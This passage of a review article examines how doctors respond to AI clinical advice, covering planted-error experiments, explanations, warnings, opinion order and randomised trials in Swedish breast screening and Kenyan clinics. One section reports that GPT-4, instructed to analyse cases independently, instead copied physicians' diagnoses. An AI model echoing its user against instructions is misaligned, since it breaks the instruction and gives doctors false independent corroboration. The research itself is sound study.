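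In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong advice from a human colleague has the same effect. They also argued that whether a doctor defers to advice or scrutinises it should depend on how well the doctor and the adviser each perform.

The trial couldn't test the first objection because it had no group of physicians who received the same errors under a colleague's name. Without one, it can't show whether physicians place a special trust in machines or are just willing to take advice. The difference may matter little to the patient, but it affects the remedy. If people follow any confident adviser, warnings about AI in particular may not address the cause. An AI's errors can also spread further, since the same fault in a program can reach every hospital that uses it, while a mistaken colleague misleads only the doctors who ask.

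Arithmetic supports the second objection. Suppose a doctor is right in 75% of cases, the AI is right in 90%, and they make errors independently. Only the AI is right in 22.5% of cases (0.90 × 0.25), and only the doctor is right in 7.5% (0.10 × 0.75). When only one of them is right, it is therefore three times as likely to be the AI. If planted errors reduce the AI's accuracy to 50%, it is three times as likely to be the doctor. The physicians in the trial got no feedback from which they could work out which situation they were in, and deferring to ChatGPT may have been sensible given what they knew about it.

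But a policy that is sensible on average still lets through every error that nobody spots. A hospital wants its doctors to be able to tell which recommendations are wrong, and relative performance doesn't show whether a particular recommendation is right. *Human AI dyads need new evaluation models*, HealthManagement.org's summary of a 2026 article by Rodman and Zwaan, proposes testing whether doctor and AI together do better than human reasoning alone. The Pakistani trial doesn't make this comparison, so it can't show that these physicians would have been better off without ChatGPT.

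### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Doctors see many patients and sometimes find out what happened to them, so they might eventually learn to distrust an AI that is systematically wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians.

Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether that patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug's effectiveness was the same in both groups. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

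| | Drug works (105 physicians) | Drug is useless (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with / without the drug | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Gave the drug to "high" / "low" patients | 89% / 56% | 78% / 37% |
| Rated effectiveness in "high" / "low" patients | 69.5 / 51.0 | 67.6 / 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians withheld a drug from many patients who would have benefited. In the second, they concluded that an ineffective drug worked, and that it worked better in the patients the AI had picked out. After 60 patients, the physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability 3.65 out of 5 on average, above the neutral midpoint. Neither that rating nor their general attitude to AI predicted how closely they followed the AI's labels when deciding whether to give the drug.

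The physicians' own choices made the labels look right. In the first experiment, an average physician gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "high" patients and 17 of the 30 "low" ones. With the programmed recovery rates, that physician would see about 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second. The difference arose because fewer of the "low" patients got the drug, but the AI seems to have predicted it. To notice that the labels were wrong, the physician had to compare only the treated patients, 70% of whom recovered in both groups.

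To discover that the drug was useless, physicians had to make a different comparison, between treated and untreated patients. But in the second experiment the average physician left only six or seven "high" patients untreated. In both experiments the ratings for "high" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. This would be expected if physicians judged the drug by how many treated patients recovered and overlooked how many would have recovered without it.

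Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have acted reasonably. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had not been told that the AI might be unreliable, and had been trained to follow established classifications unless they had a strong reason not to. The researchers argue that the effectiveness ratings, at least, should have reflected the evidence. The task was also artificial, and the researchers relied on the participants' own word that they were doctors.

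No group saw labels from a human expert, so these experiments can't show a special trust in AI either. The same team found the same pattern in an earlier version that used ordinary internet users and didn't emphasize that the labels came from AI. This fits Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's point about colleagues.

Feedback in a hospital is much poorer than in this experiment. If an AI rates the breathless man low-risk and his doctor therefore orders no scan, nobody finds the clot that would prove the AI wrong. He may get worse at home or turn up at another hospital, and his doctor may never hear of it. Doctors who follow an AI's all-clears lose much of the evidence they need to correct it. Scanning a sample of the patients it clears would restore some of that evidence.

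### How the error rate changes the result

Planted-error studies can show that wrong advice misleads doctors, but they can't be used to estimate how many patients AI advice will harm, because the researchers choose how often the advice is wrong. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the main set of mammograms and in half of the flawed ChatGPT cases. Sheikh, Alizai and colleagues also used half, three of six, when they tested a nudge against automation bias in 72 physicians. In the experiments of Vinas and colleagues, the labels carried no information.

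Even if readers' tendency to overlook the cancers a program misses stays the same, the program could help or harm their overall performance depending on how many it misses. In the Nottingham test set, readers' sensitivity fell by 32 points on the cancers that the program missed. If a program misses 10% of cancers, the same drop lowers overall sensitivity by 3.2 points, so the program must raise sensitivity by about 3.6 points on the other 90% to make up for it. If it misses 35%, as the Nottingham program did, the loss is 11.2 points, and it must raise sensitivity by about 17 points on the rest.

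Doctors may behave differently at different error rates. A doctor who meets three bad recommendations in six cases may become suspicious and check the others more carefully, while one who has seen 200 good ones in a row may stop checking. If so, planted-error studies would understate how often doctors miss a rare error. In the RSNA release, Dratsch worried about automation bias in screening because the work is so repetitive.

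Planted errors may also differ in kind from the errors AI systems make on their own. They may be more obvious, or more carefully disguised. A real system may fail on images that are hard for doctors too, in which case doctors will miss its errors even without automation bias. Researchers therefore need to compare planted errors with real ones.

### Errors that nobody planted

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department where an LLM drafted discharge summaries. The investigators, who posted the trial on medRxiv in October 2026, randomised 153 children to summaries assembled from a template or drafted by the model, and analysed 117 (59 with the template and 58 with the model). Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 model drafts before signing them.

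The doctors removed 18 of 22 statements that the model had added without support in the record, but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly. An unsupported statement may stand out to a doctor who has just examined the child, while a wrong expansion may be harder to notice because it stands in for something that was in the notes and sounds medically plausible. "PE", for instance, can mean pulmonary embolism, pleural effusion or physical examination.

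Yesil calls human oversight here an illusion, but the results don't support so strong a claim. The clinicians removed 24 of the 44 errors of these two types, and the investigators rated no discrepancy in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. However, with only 58 AI-drafted records, the true rate of serious errors in such records could still be as high as about 5%. The errors were also in paperwork written after the medical decisions, so the trial is better evidence about how doctors proofread than about how they diagnose.

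Doctors do not always copy what an AI gives them. In the trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they noticed particular errors.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) covers natural errors in much more detail. Thirteen ear specialists and trainees diagnosed 100 images of eardrums, first alone and three months later with an AI's diagnosis on the screen. For each image, they chose between chronic infection with a hole in the eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, and neither. The AI was right about 95 of the images. The doctors' accuracy rose from 64% alone to 90% with the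 AI.

In 499 of the 1,300 judgements, the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. The doctors then accepted the AI's diagnosis 395 times and were right 379 times. They rejected it 104 times and were right only 33 times (31.7%).

Overall, the doctors corrected 384 of their initial errors and replaced 46 right answers with wrong ones. In 33 of those 46, the first diagnosis had already agreed with the AI, so the AI's advice can't have prompted the change. Yi and colleagues think the doctors judged the same image differently three months later. The doctors therefore gave up at most 13 right answers because the AI disagreed.

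The 31.7% mostly reflects doctors overriding the AI when it was right, rather than failing to notice its mistakes. The published counts make it possible to separate these two errors, to within about five judgements in each cell.

| | Doctor finally right | Doctor finally wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (95 images) | 1,135 | 100 | 1,235 |
| AI wrong (5 images) | 35 | 30 | 65 |

When the AI was wrong, the doctors ended up wrong nearly half the time, compared with 8% when it was right. But the AI had diagnosed the image correctly in about 100 of the roughly 130 remaining errors. In about two-thirds of those 100, the doctor was wrong at first and didn't correct the error after seeing the right answer. The rest were the unexplained changes of mind. A campaign to make these doctors more sceptical of AI would target the 30 errors in the bottom row, but could easily add to the 100 above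 them.

The most experienced doctors were not the best at judging when to reject the AI. The otology professors rejected it in 34% of disagreements, compared with 16% for senior residents and 20% for junior residents. When they rejected it, the professors were right 42% of the time, senior residents 47% and junior residents 17%. Senior residents had the highest final accuracy, at 93.8%, compared with 89.7% for the professors. Medical Economics, reporting on a 2026 essay in JAMA, describes a similar tendency to override algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate, which is strongest among highly trained experts. Experts' independence partly protected them from wrong advice in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, but it can also lead them to reject correct advice.

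All 65 judgements in the bottom row come from five images, so they are a poor guide to how doctors would handle other AI errors. The answers counted as correct were those two otologists agreed on, and the same two had labelled the AI's training images. Some of the professors' overrides may therefore have been marked wrong only because the professors didn't follow the labelling conventions the AI had learned. The doctors also took a median of three seconds per image, had no patient to examine, and weren't told how confident the AI was.

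Always following the AI would have reduced the number of errors from about 130 to 65. It would have added about 35 errors on the five images that the AI got wrong and removed about 100 on the others. The doctors' overrides and changes of mind would therefore have done more good than harm only if each error they prevented was about three times as harmful as each error they caused. This seems unlikely for eardrums, but it could be true in an emergency department if the AI's errors were missed clots and the doctors' errors were needless scans.

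## Experiments on explanations, warnings and who goes first

AI advice helps most when doctors accept it if it is right and reject it if it is wrong. A useful design widens the gap between how often doctors accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Simply telling them to trust an AI more, or to trust it less, would affect both kinds of advice. A useful design also keeps the AI's opinion separate from the doctor's, because an AI that repeats a doctor's mistake cannot correct it.

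### Explanations

Regulators have encouraged developers to make AI programs explain their advice, so that clinicians can spot faulty reasoning. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The clinicians read case descriptions and viewed chest X-rays of patients whose lungs were suddenly failing. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (lasting damage to the airways) was to be the cause.

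Each clinician judged two cases alone, three with a standard AI program and three with a program that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps, which colour the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the program. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with confidence intervals.

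| Program | Advice only | Advice with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased program, the heat maps recovered only 2.3 points, and the confidence interval (−2.7 to 7.2) is consistent with no benefit. Even at the top of that range, more than a third of the loss would remain.

The heat maps did contain the clue clinicians needed. One biased program gave a high chance of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted low bone density, which is a sign of age. A University of Michigan account of the study describes a patient without pneumonia whose heat map clearly marked areas outside the lungs. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. In Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Sarah Jabbour points out that an explanation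 helps only if the clinician understands what it means.

A heat map shows which parts of an image a program relied on, but not what it inferred from them. To catch the age bias, a clinician had to notice that the colour lay over bone, guess that the program was estimating age from the bone, and conclude that the prediction was worthless. Reading the X-ray again may be easier. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

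Heat maps may not add much to good advice either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time working alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heat map could easily be due to chance.

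A language model's fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, even though an explanation in words with a cited source sounds easier to check than a patch of colour. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which AI-written explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses presented to them, even though the explanations contained errors.

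*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured this effect separately for right and wrong advice. Its 46 physicians gave 736 answers to case questions, first alone and then with a language model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The next table covers questions where the physician and the model disagreed and one was right.

| Model's answer | Physicians corrected their own wrong answer | Physicians gave up their own right answer |
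|---|---|---|
| Without a supporting citation | 34% | 8% |
| With a supporting citation | 77% | 65% |

Physicians accepted far more right advice when it came with a citation, but their acceptance of wrong advice rose even more, shrinking the gap between the two rates from 26 percentage points to 12. At these rates, citations would produce a net gain in right answers only if the model were right in more than 57% of its disagreements with physicians. The questions themselves may explain part of the difference, because the table compares different answers, not the same answer with and without a citation.

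Explanations sometimes improve judgement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes an experiment that gave clinicians both right and wrong recommendations. Those who saw explanations did better overall at accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. However, the review links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians find very reassuring. Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that explanations had less consistent effects than clinicians' existing attitudes. In 10 of 11 studies, those attitudes affected how readily clinicians accepted the AI's recommendations.

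Ease of checking may account for much of this inconsistency. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network and 210 others corrected spelling and grammar. Full explanations protected them from wrong suggestions better than partial explanations did, and partial explanations were better than none. Anyone can check a proposed route by adding up the distances. The medical equivalent would be an explanation that cites a specific fact in the record. If an AI flags a possible clot because a nurse noted a swollen calf, the doctor can examine the patient's leg. An explanation such as "features consistent with heart failure" doesn't give the doctor a specific finding to check.

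### Warnings

A system can also warn doctors when its advice is likely to be wrong. The team that had found physicians vulnerable to planted errors after its 20-hour course tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). In this randomised trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

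One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on medical tests and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating with a traffic-light symbol. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The general accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it can make physicians more or less trusting but cannot tell them which recommendation to doubt. The traffic light can. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each state their confidence in the recommendation, and the average sets the colour:

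- Red means that the average is below ChatGPT's general accuracy.
- Orange means that it is above that level but below 100%.
- Green means that all three models are 100% confident.

Suppose ChatGPT's general accuracy is 85% and it attributes the breathless man's symptoms to his heart failure. If the three models rate that answer at 90%, 75% and 60%, the average is 75% and the light turns red, which gives his doctor a reason to reconsider and perhaps order a scan. But if all three models make the same mistake and rate the answer at 95%, 93% and 91%, the light is orange, as it would be for much of the sound advice.

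How well the warning works therefore depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. If each model overlooks 20% of wrong recommendations, all three overlook 0.8% when their errors are independent and 20% when they always overlook the same ones. Real models probably fall in between, since Zöller and colleagues found that language models tend to share mistakes. One of the three checkers here is also the model that gave the advice.

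The planted errors probably made the checkers look better than they would be in a hospital. The researchers had added these errors to ChatGPT's recommendations, so GPT-5.1 was checking errors it had not made, and it would be more likely to approve its own.

Wrong advice was also unusually common in the trial, and warnings are less reliable when errors are rare. If a warning light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, 89% of red lights mark wrong recommendations when half of all recommendations are wrong, but only 30% do when 5% are wrong.

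The 7.6-point gain is an average over sound and flawed advice. If it came entirely from the three flawed cases, physicians scored about 15 points higher on those, but some of it could come from physicians accepting more of the sound advice. No group saw the traffic light without the general accuracy figure. The researchers also did not test having the software withhold or revise recommendations that the checking models reject, which would protect even doctors who ignore warnings.

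### Who goes first

Whether the doctor or the AI gives an opinion first may affect how much one influences the other. Everett, Bunning and colleagues studied this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), with 70 US physicians and the six written cases from Goh and colleagues' study. They gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with a doctor, then randomly assigned physicians to see its analysis before or after giving their own answers.

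The AI also wrote a comparison of the two opinions. It listed the candidate diagnoses in a table, marked whether each came from the physician, the AI or both, and summarized the evidence for and against each one. Physicians could then question the AI before giving their final answers. Those who had answered first saw the comparison immediately after the AI's analysis, and the others could ask for it.

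| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physician with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% comes from the initial answers of the physicians who went first, so part of their 7-point gain may be due to a second look, as in the ALLIANCE trial. The other group answered only once, so a second look cannot explain its lead of 9.9 points over ordinary resources (confidence interval 4.7 to 15). Neither group did better than the AI alone.

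In the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than those without it. Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the larger gain. Requiring their physicians to paste the whole case into the system may also have helped, because it ensured a full analysis, whereas Goh's physicians could ask narrow questions. Everett's physicians were also more used to AI, since only 8% had never used a generative system, compared with 32% in Goh's trial. No group used the AI without access to the written comparison, so the comparison's contribution is unknown. The AI failed to display the comparison in 10% of the cases where the physician went first.

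Physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 3 points higher overall than those who saw it second, which could be chance (−1.7 to 7.6). The researchers had enough cases to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

That advantage probably depends on how good the AI is. GPT-4 outscored the unaided physicians, so an early push towards its answers would usually have helped. An early push from a weaker AI would do more harm. The researchers planted no errors, so their scores mainly reflect how well the AI corrected physicians rather than the reverse. One physician who saw the AI's analysis first did notice that it had wrongly reported a fever. The patient's recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold.

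When physicians went first, their opinions influenced the AI, even though the researchers had instructed it to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's answers. The researchers later checked 58 cases, half from each group. The AI's five diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of cases when it had seen the physician's list, and in 3% when it had answered first. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

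When the AI copies the physician's diagnoses, it has only two of its five places left for other ideas. Copying also makes the written comparison misleading, because it lists a diagnosis the AI took from the physician as one that both proposed. The physician may then mistake the AI's agreement for independent evidence.

Software could prevent this by sending the model only the case, storing its answer and showing it only after the doctor has recorded an opinion. Everett and colleagues did not test this arrangement. Lopez and colleagues' results for Gemini 3 Pro suggest that newer models may copy doctors less.

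*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, a smaller experiment, found an unexpected difference between the two orders. It used 82 difficult hormone and metabolic cases and PULSE, a language model agent that proposes diagnoses, searches the medical literature and then revises its answer. Some physicians diagnosed each case alone before consulting PULSE (serial use), while others had its output from the start (concurrent use). Without help, junior specialists averaged 34.6% and residents 23.4%.

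| Group | First choice right | Correlation with PULSE |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE alone | 57.3% | |
| Five junior specialists, serial | 47.6–56.1% | 0.72–0.88 |
| Three junior specialists, concurrent | 45.1–59.8% | 0.29–0.60 |
| Three residents, concurrent | 48.8–62.2% | 0.39–0.75 |

Physicians in the serial group ended up closer to PULSE than those in the concurrent group, even though they had already committed to a diagnosis. PULSE's output may have stood out because it was the only new information when they returned to the case. Physicians in the concurrent group were right when PULSE was wrong in 3.7% to 17.1% of cases, but they were wrong when PULSE was right in 7.3% to 24.4%.

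The experiment had only 11 physicians, so differences between individuals could explain these results. The best resident beat PULSE by just four cases. This experiment and Everett's trial give little reason to expect that having the doctor go first will, by itself, make the final diagnosis more accurate. But the radiologists in Cabitza and colleagues' knee-scan experiment did well when they gave their own opinion first, so the best order may depend on the task and the strength of the AI.

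### Making doctors stop and think

Requiring doctors to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick judgement so that the person has to reason it through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. Its examples include checklists, a "diagnostic time-out" and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before they accept a diagnosis.

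Teaching doctors to do this for themselves has a poor record. In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (2014), Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues gave 145 Canadian medical students a 90-minute seminar on two biases: stopping the search after finding a first diagnosis, and choosing a familiar disease over a rarer one that fits better. Another 46 students had no seminar.

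In an exam more than three weeks later, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others looked for a second diagnosis when there was one. In each group, 45% identified the rarer disease. The researchers assigned whole classes in sequence, not at random, and had too few students to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 20 percentage points. A modest benefit is possible, and experienced doctors, who rely more on quick judgements, might gain more than students.

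A prompt during the case might work better than a lesson weeks earlier. O'Sullivan and Schofield tested an online tool of this kind in a randomised trial in 2017 and 2018 (*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*). The tool had no measurable overall effect on clinicians' biases, according to an evidence review by Monash Health (2020).

Neither of these tests involved AI. Outside medicine, people who had to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong relied on it less than people who saw ordinary explanations, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. But people often found the most effective versions of this cognitive forcing frustrating or cumbersome. That is a serious drawback in a busy emergency department, where a doctor may type anything to get past a compulsory text box. *Who Does What?* notes that cognitive forcing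 can add to physicians' alert fatigue, and that some researchers have found it worsens automation bias.

*AI Watchdog* describes an experiment closer to medicine, in which 373 participants made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people with little inclination for effortful thinking, who most need such methods.

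*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes a more radical change: the AI would support the doctor's own reasoning instead of recommending and defending an answer. For the breathless man, the AI might list the findings for and against heart failure, pneumonia and a lung clot. Automation bias should be weaker because the doctor would have no recommendation to accept, though a one-sided selection of evidence could still mislead. The AI would also need to be allowed to add diagnoses, or it could not help a doctor who had never thought of a clot. The proposal is plausible, but the paper does not test it clinically.

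### What a hospital could use now

Keeping the doctor's opinion out of the AI's first analysis is the easiest of these measures to justify. It takes almost no effort, and Everett's figures of 48% and 3% suggest that it preserves much more of the AI's independence. Researchers still need to show that it improves final diagnoses.

One randomised trial supports case-specific warnings. Before relying on them, a hospital should test the checking models on its own AI's real mistakes. Showing doctors a strong AI's answer first may improve their decisions, but there is no good evidence that it helps them catch the AI's errors. Having doctors record their own judgement first is better supported as a way to document who changed whose mind than as a way to raise accuracy.

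Forcing doctors to reflect is a plausible safeguard against wrong AI advice, but it is unproven in medicine. Heat maps and citations may be useful for other reasons, but hospitals should not rely on them to protect against wrong advice.

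## Randomised trials with real patients

A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if it changes the treatment, the treatment works, and the patient would not have recovered anyway. The experiments above ended with the doctor's answer. Trials that measure deaths, complications or late cancers also test whether a better answer helps the patient, and a large gain in accuracy can lead to a much smaller improvement in these outcomes.

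If 120 of 10,000 breathless emergency patients have a lung clot and doctors miss 20% of the clots, they miss 24. An AI that halved the misses would catch 12 more clots, raising sensitivity from 80% to 90%. Going by Newman-Toker and colleagues' figures, this would prevent serious harm in only about six of the 10,000 patients. If 4% of all these patients would otherwise die or suffer serious harm within three months, from any cause, the AI would lower that to 3.94%. A trial would need well over a million patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

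Researchers still run such trials because other evidence leaves the cause of an improvement in doubt. When a hospital installs an AI system and deaths fall, the reason may be new staff, a mild winter or healthier patients. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, even in things nobody recorded. Researchers can randomise individual patients, or they can randomise clinicians, wards or whole hospitals so that doctors do not apply what they learn from the AI to patients in the comparison group. But if a trial with 10,000 patients randomises its 100 clinicians, it has only 100 units to distribute between the groups, so one group can easily get better clinicians or sicker patients by chance.

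Until recently, few researchers tried to measure survival. In *When medical AI is lifesaving* (2024), Eric Topol counted 88 published randomised trials of medical AI. Most measured an intermediate result, such as finding a polyp in the colon, and none aimed mainly to reduce deaths.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over part of the second radiologist's work in mammography screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support.

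In the AI group, a commercial program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that reading work fell by 44%, which implies that roughly one mammogram in nine had two readers.

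The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Readers missed some of these cancers on the mammogram, while others grew later. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, meaning that it tested whether AI-supported screening was at most slightly worse than standard screening. The researchers decided in advance to tolerate up to 20% more interval cancers, so the confidence interval for the ratio between the groups had to stay below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed. Because the interval includes 1, the trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

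The next table adds group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The numbers of cancers found at screening are calculated from the sensitivities and the numbers of interval cancers.

| | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
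| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI therefore reduced missed cancers and left false alarms unchanged. Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11, so the AI group had about 65 more diagnosed cancers in total. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers. Much of the difference is probably cancers that the two radiologists in the other group missed and that a later screening will find. Some may be overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that grow so slowly they would never have troubled the woman, so that treating them only harms her. Chance may account for a few.

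This affects how far we can rely on the sensitivity figures. If the AI group had contained only 355 cancers, like the other group, its 82 interval cancers would have meant a sensitivity of 76.9%. On that basis, slightly less than half of the 6.7-point gain comes from fewer interval cancers, and the rest from the extra cancers.

An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), thinks overdiagnosis unlikely because most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are the type most often suspected of being overdiagnosed. These findings are reassuring but not decisive, since a tumour may be small and confined because it grows slowly. The interval cancers suggest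 a real benefit. The AI group had fewer that were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), though the researchers report these counts only descriptively.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the AI could not clear a woman by itself, unlike the AI in the deferral system that Leibig and colleagues simulated. But it could remove the second radiologist's reading. In the study of program versions, which used Norwegian mammograms, the version from MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. Under MASAI's rule, detecting the other 12.9% would have depended on a single radiologist. A newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers.

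The same study suggests a limit to what better software can achieve. The older version gave its top score to 45.0% of interval cancers and the newer one to 44.5%. More than half of these cancers may have been too faint for the program to detect, or not yet present.

MASAI does not show that fewer women die. Its leader, Kristina Lång, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the rate of interval cancers is a very good surrogate for deaths from breast cancer, but that rate was not clearly lower in the trial. Two years of follow-up is also too short to see most of the deaths that earlier detection might prevent. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports another limitation, that the mammograms came from one manufacturer's machines. The trial does provide much stronger evidence that AI can save radiologists' time than the German programme, which did not randomise women.

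### AI Consult in Kenya

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who came to a clinic in Nairobi with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinician, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. The software picked out his raised heart rate from the notes, and a yellow box on her screen advised her to check his heart. Njeri had to examine him to find out what the raised heart rate meant. She heard an abnormal sound through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

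The tool, AI Consult, runs on GPT-4o inside the record system of Penda Health, a chain of clinics. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often has no doctor to consult. Each time the officer completes a part of the record, such as the notes, the diagnosis or the drugs, the model checks the record so far. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the officer may open or ignore. A red alert pops up, and the officer must acknowledge it but can then continue without changing anything.

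*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the quality-improvement study in which Penda first tried AI Consult. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the officers in each of 15 clinics and compared the two groups across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who knew nothing about the tool rated a sample of the records. Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (confidence interval 6.9% to 24.2%), or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

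These gains required coaching as well as software. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved (in the comparison group, the model ran but officers couldn't see its alerts). Penda then coached the officers who had the tool and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other. In the first month, before the coaching, the fall in diagnostic errors was only 6.4% and could have been due to chance.

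A bigger problem is that the physicians judged care from the written record. An alert that prompts an officer to write down a question they had already asked improves the record without changing the care. Two physicians rating the same record also agreed on whether it contained a diagnostic error only modestly more often than chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

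In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues made patients' recovery the main outcome, measured by treatment failure. Their trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 16 Penda clinics and randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 of them to AI Consult. Treatment failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a harmful event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Physicians who did not know which group a patient was in decided which cases counted as failures.

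Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The probable reason is that the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 8.6% of those in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 1.9% and 13%, respectively. If failures are more common at clinics where most officers had the AI, the AI group can have a higher overall failure rate even if the tool reduces failures at every clinic. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for two clinics.

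| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
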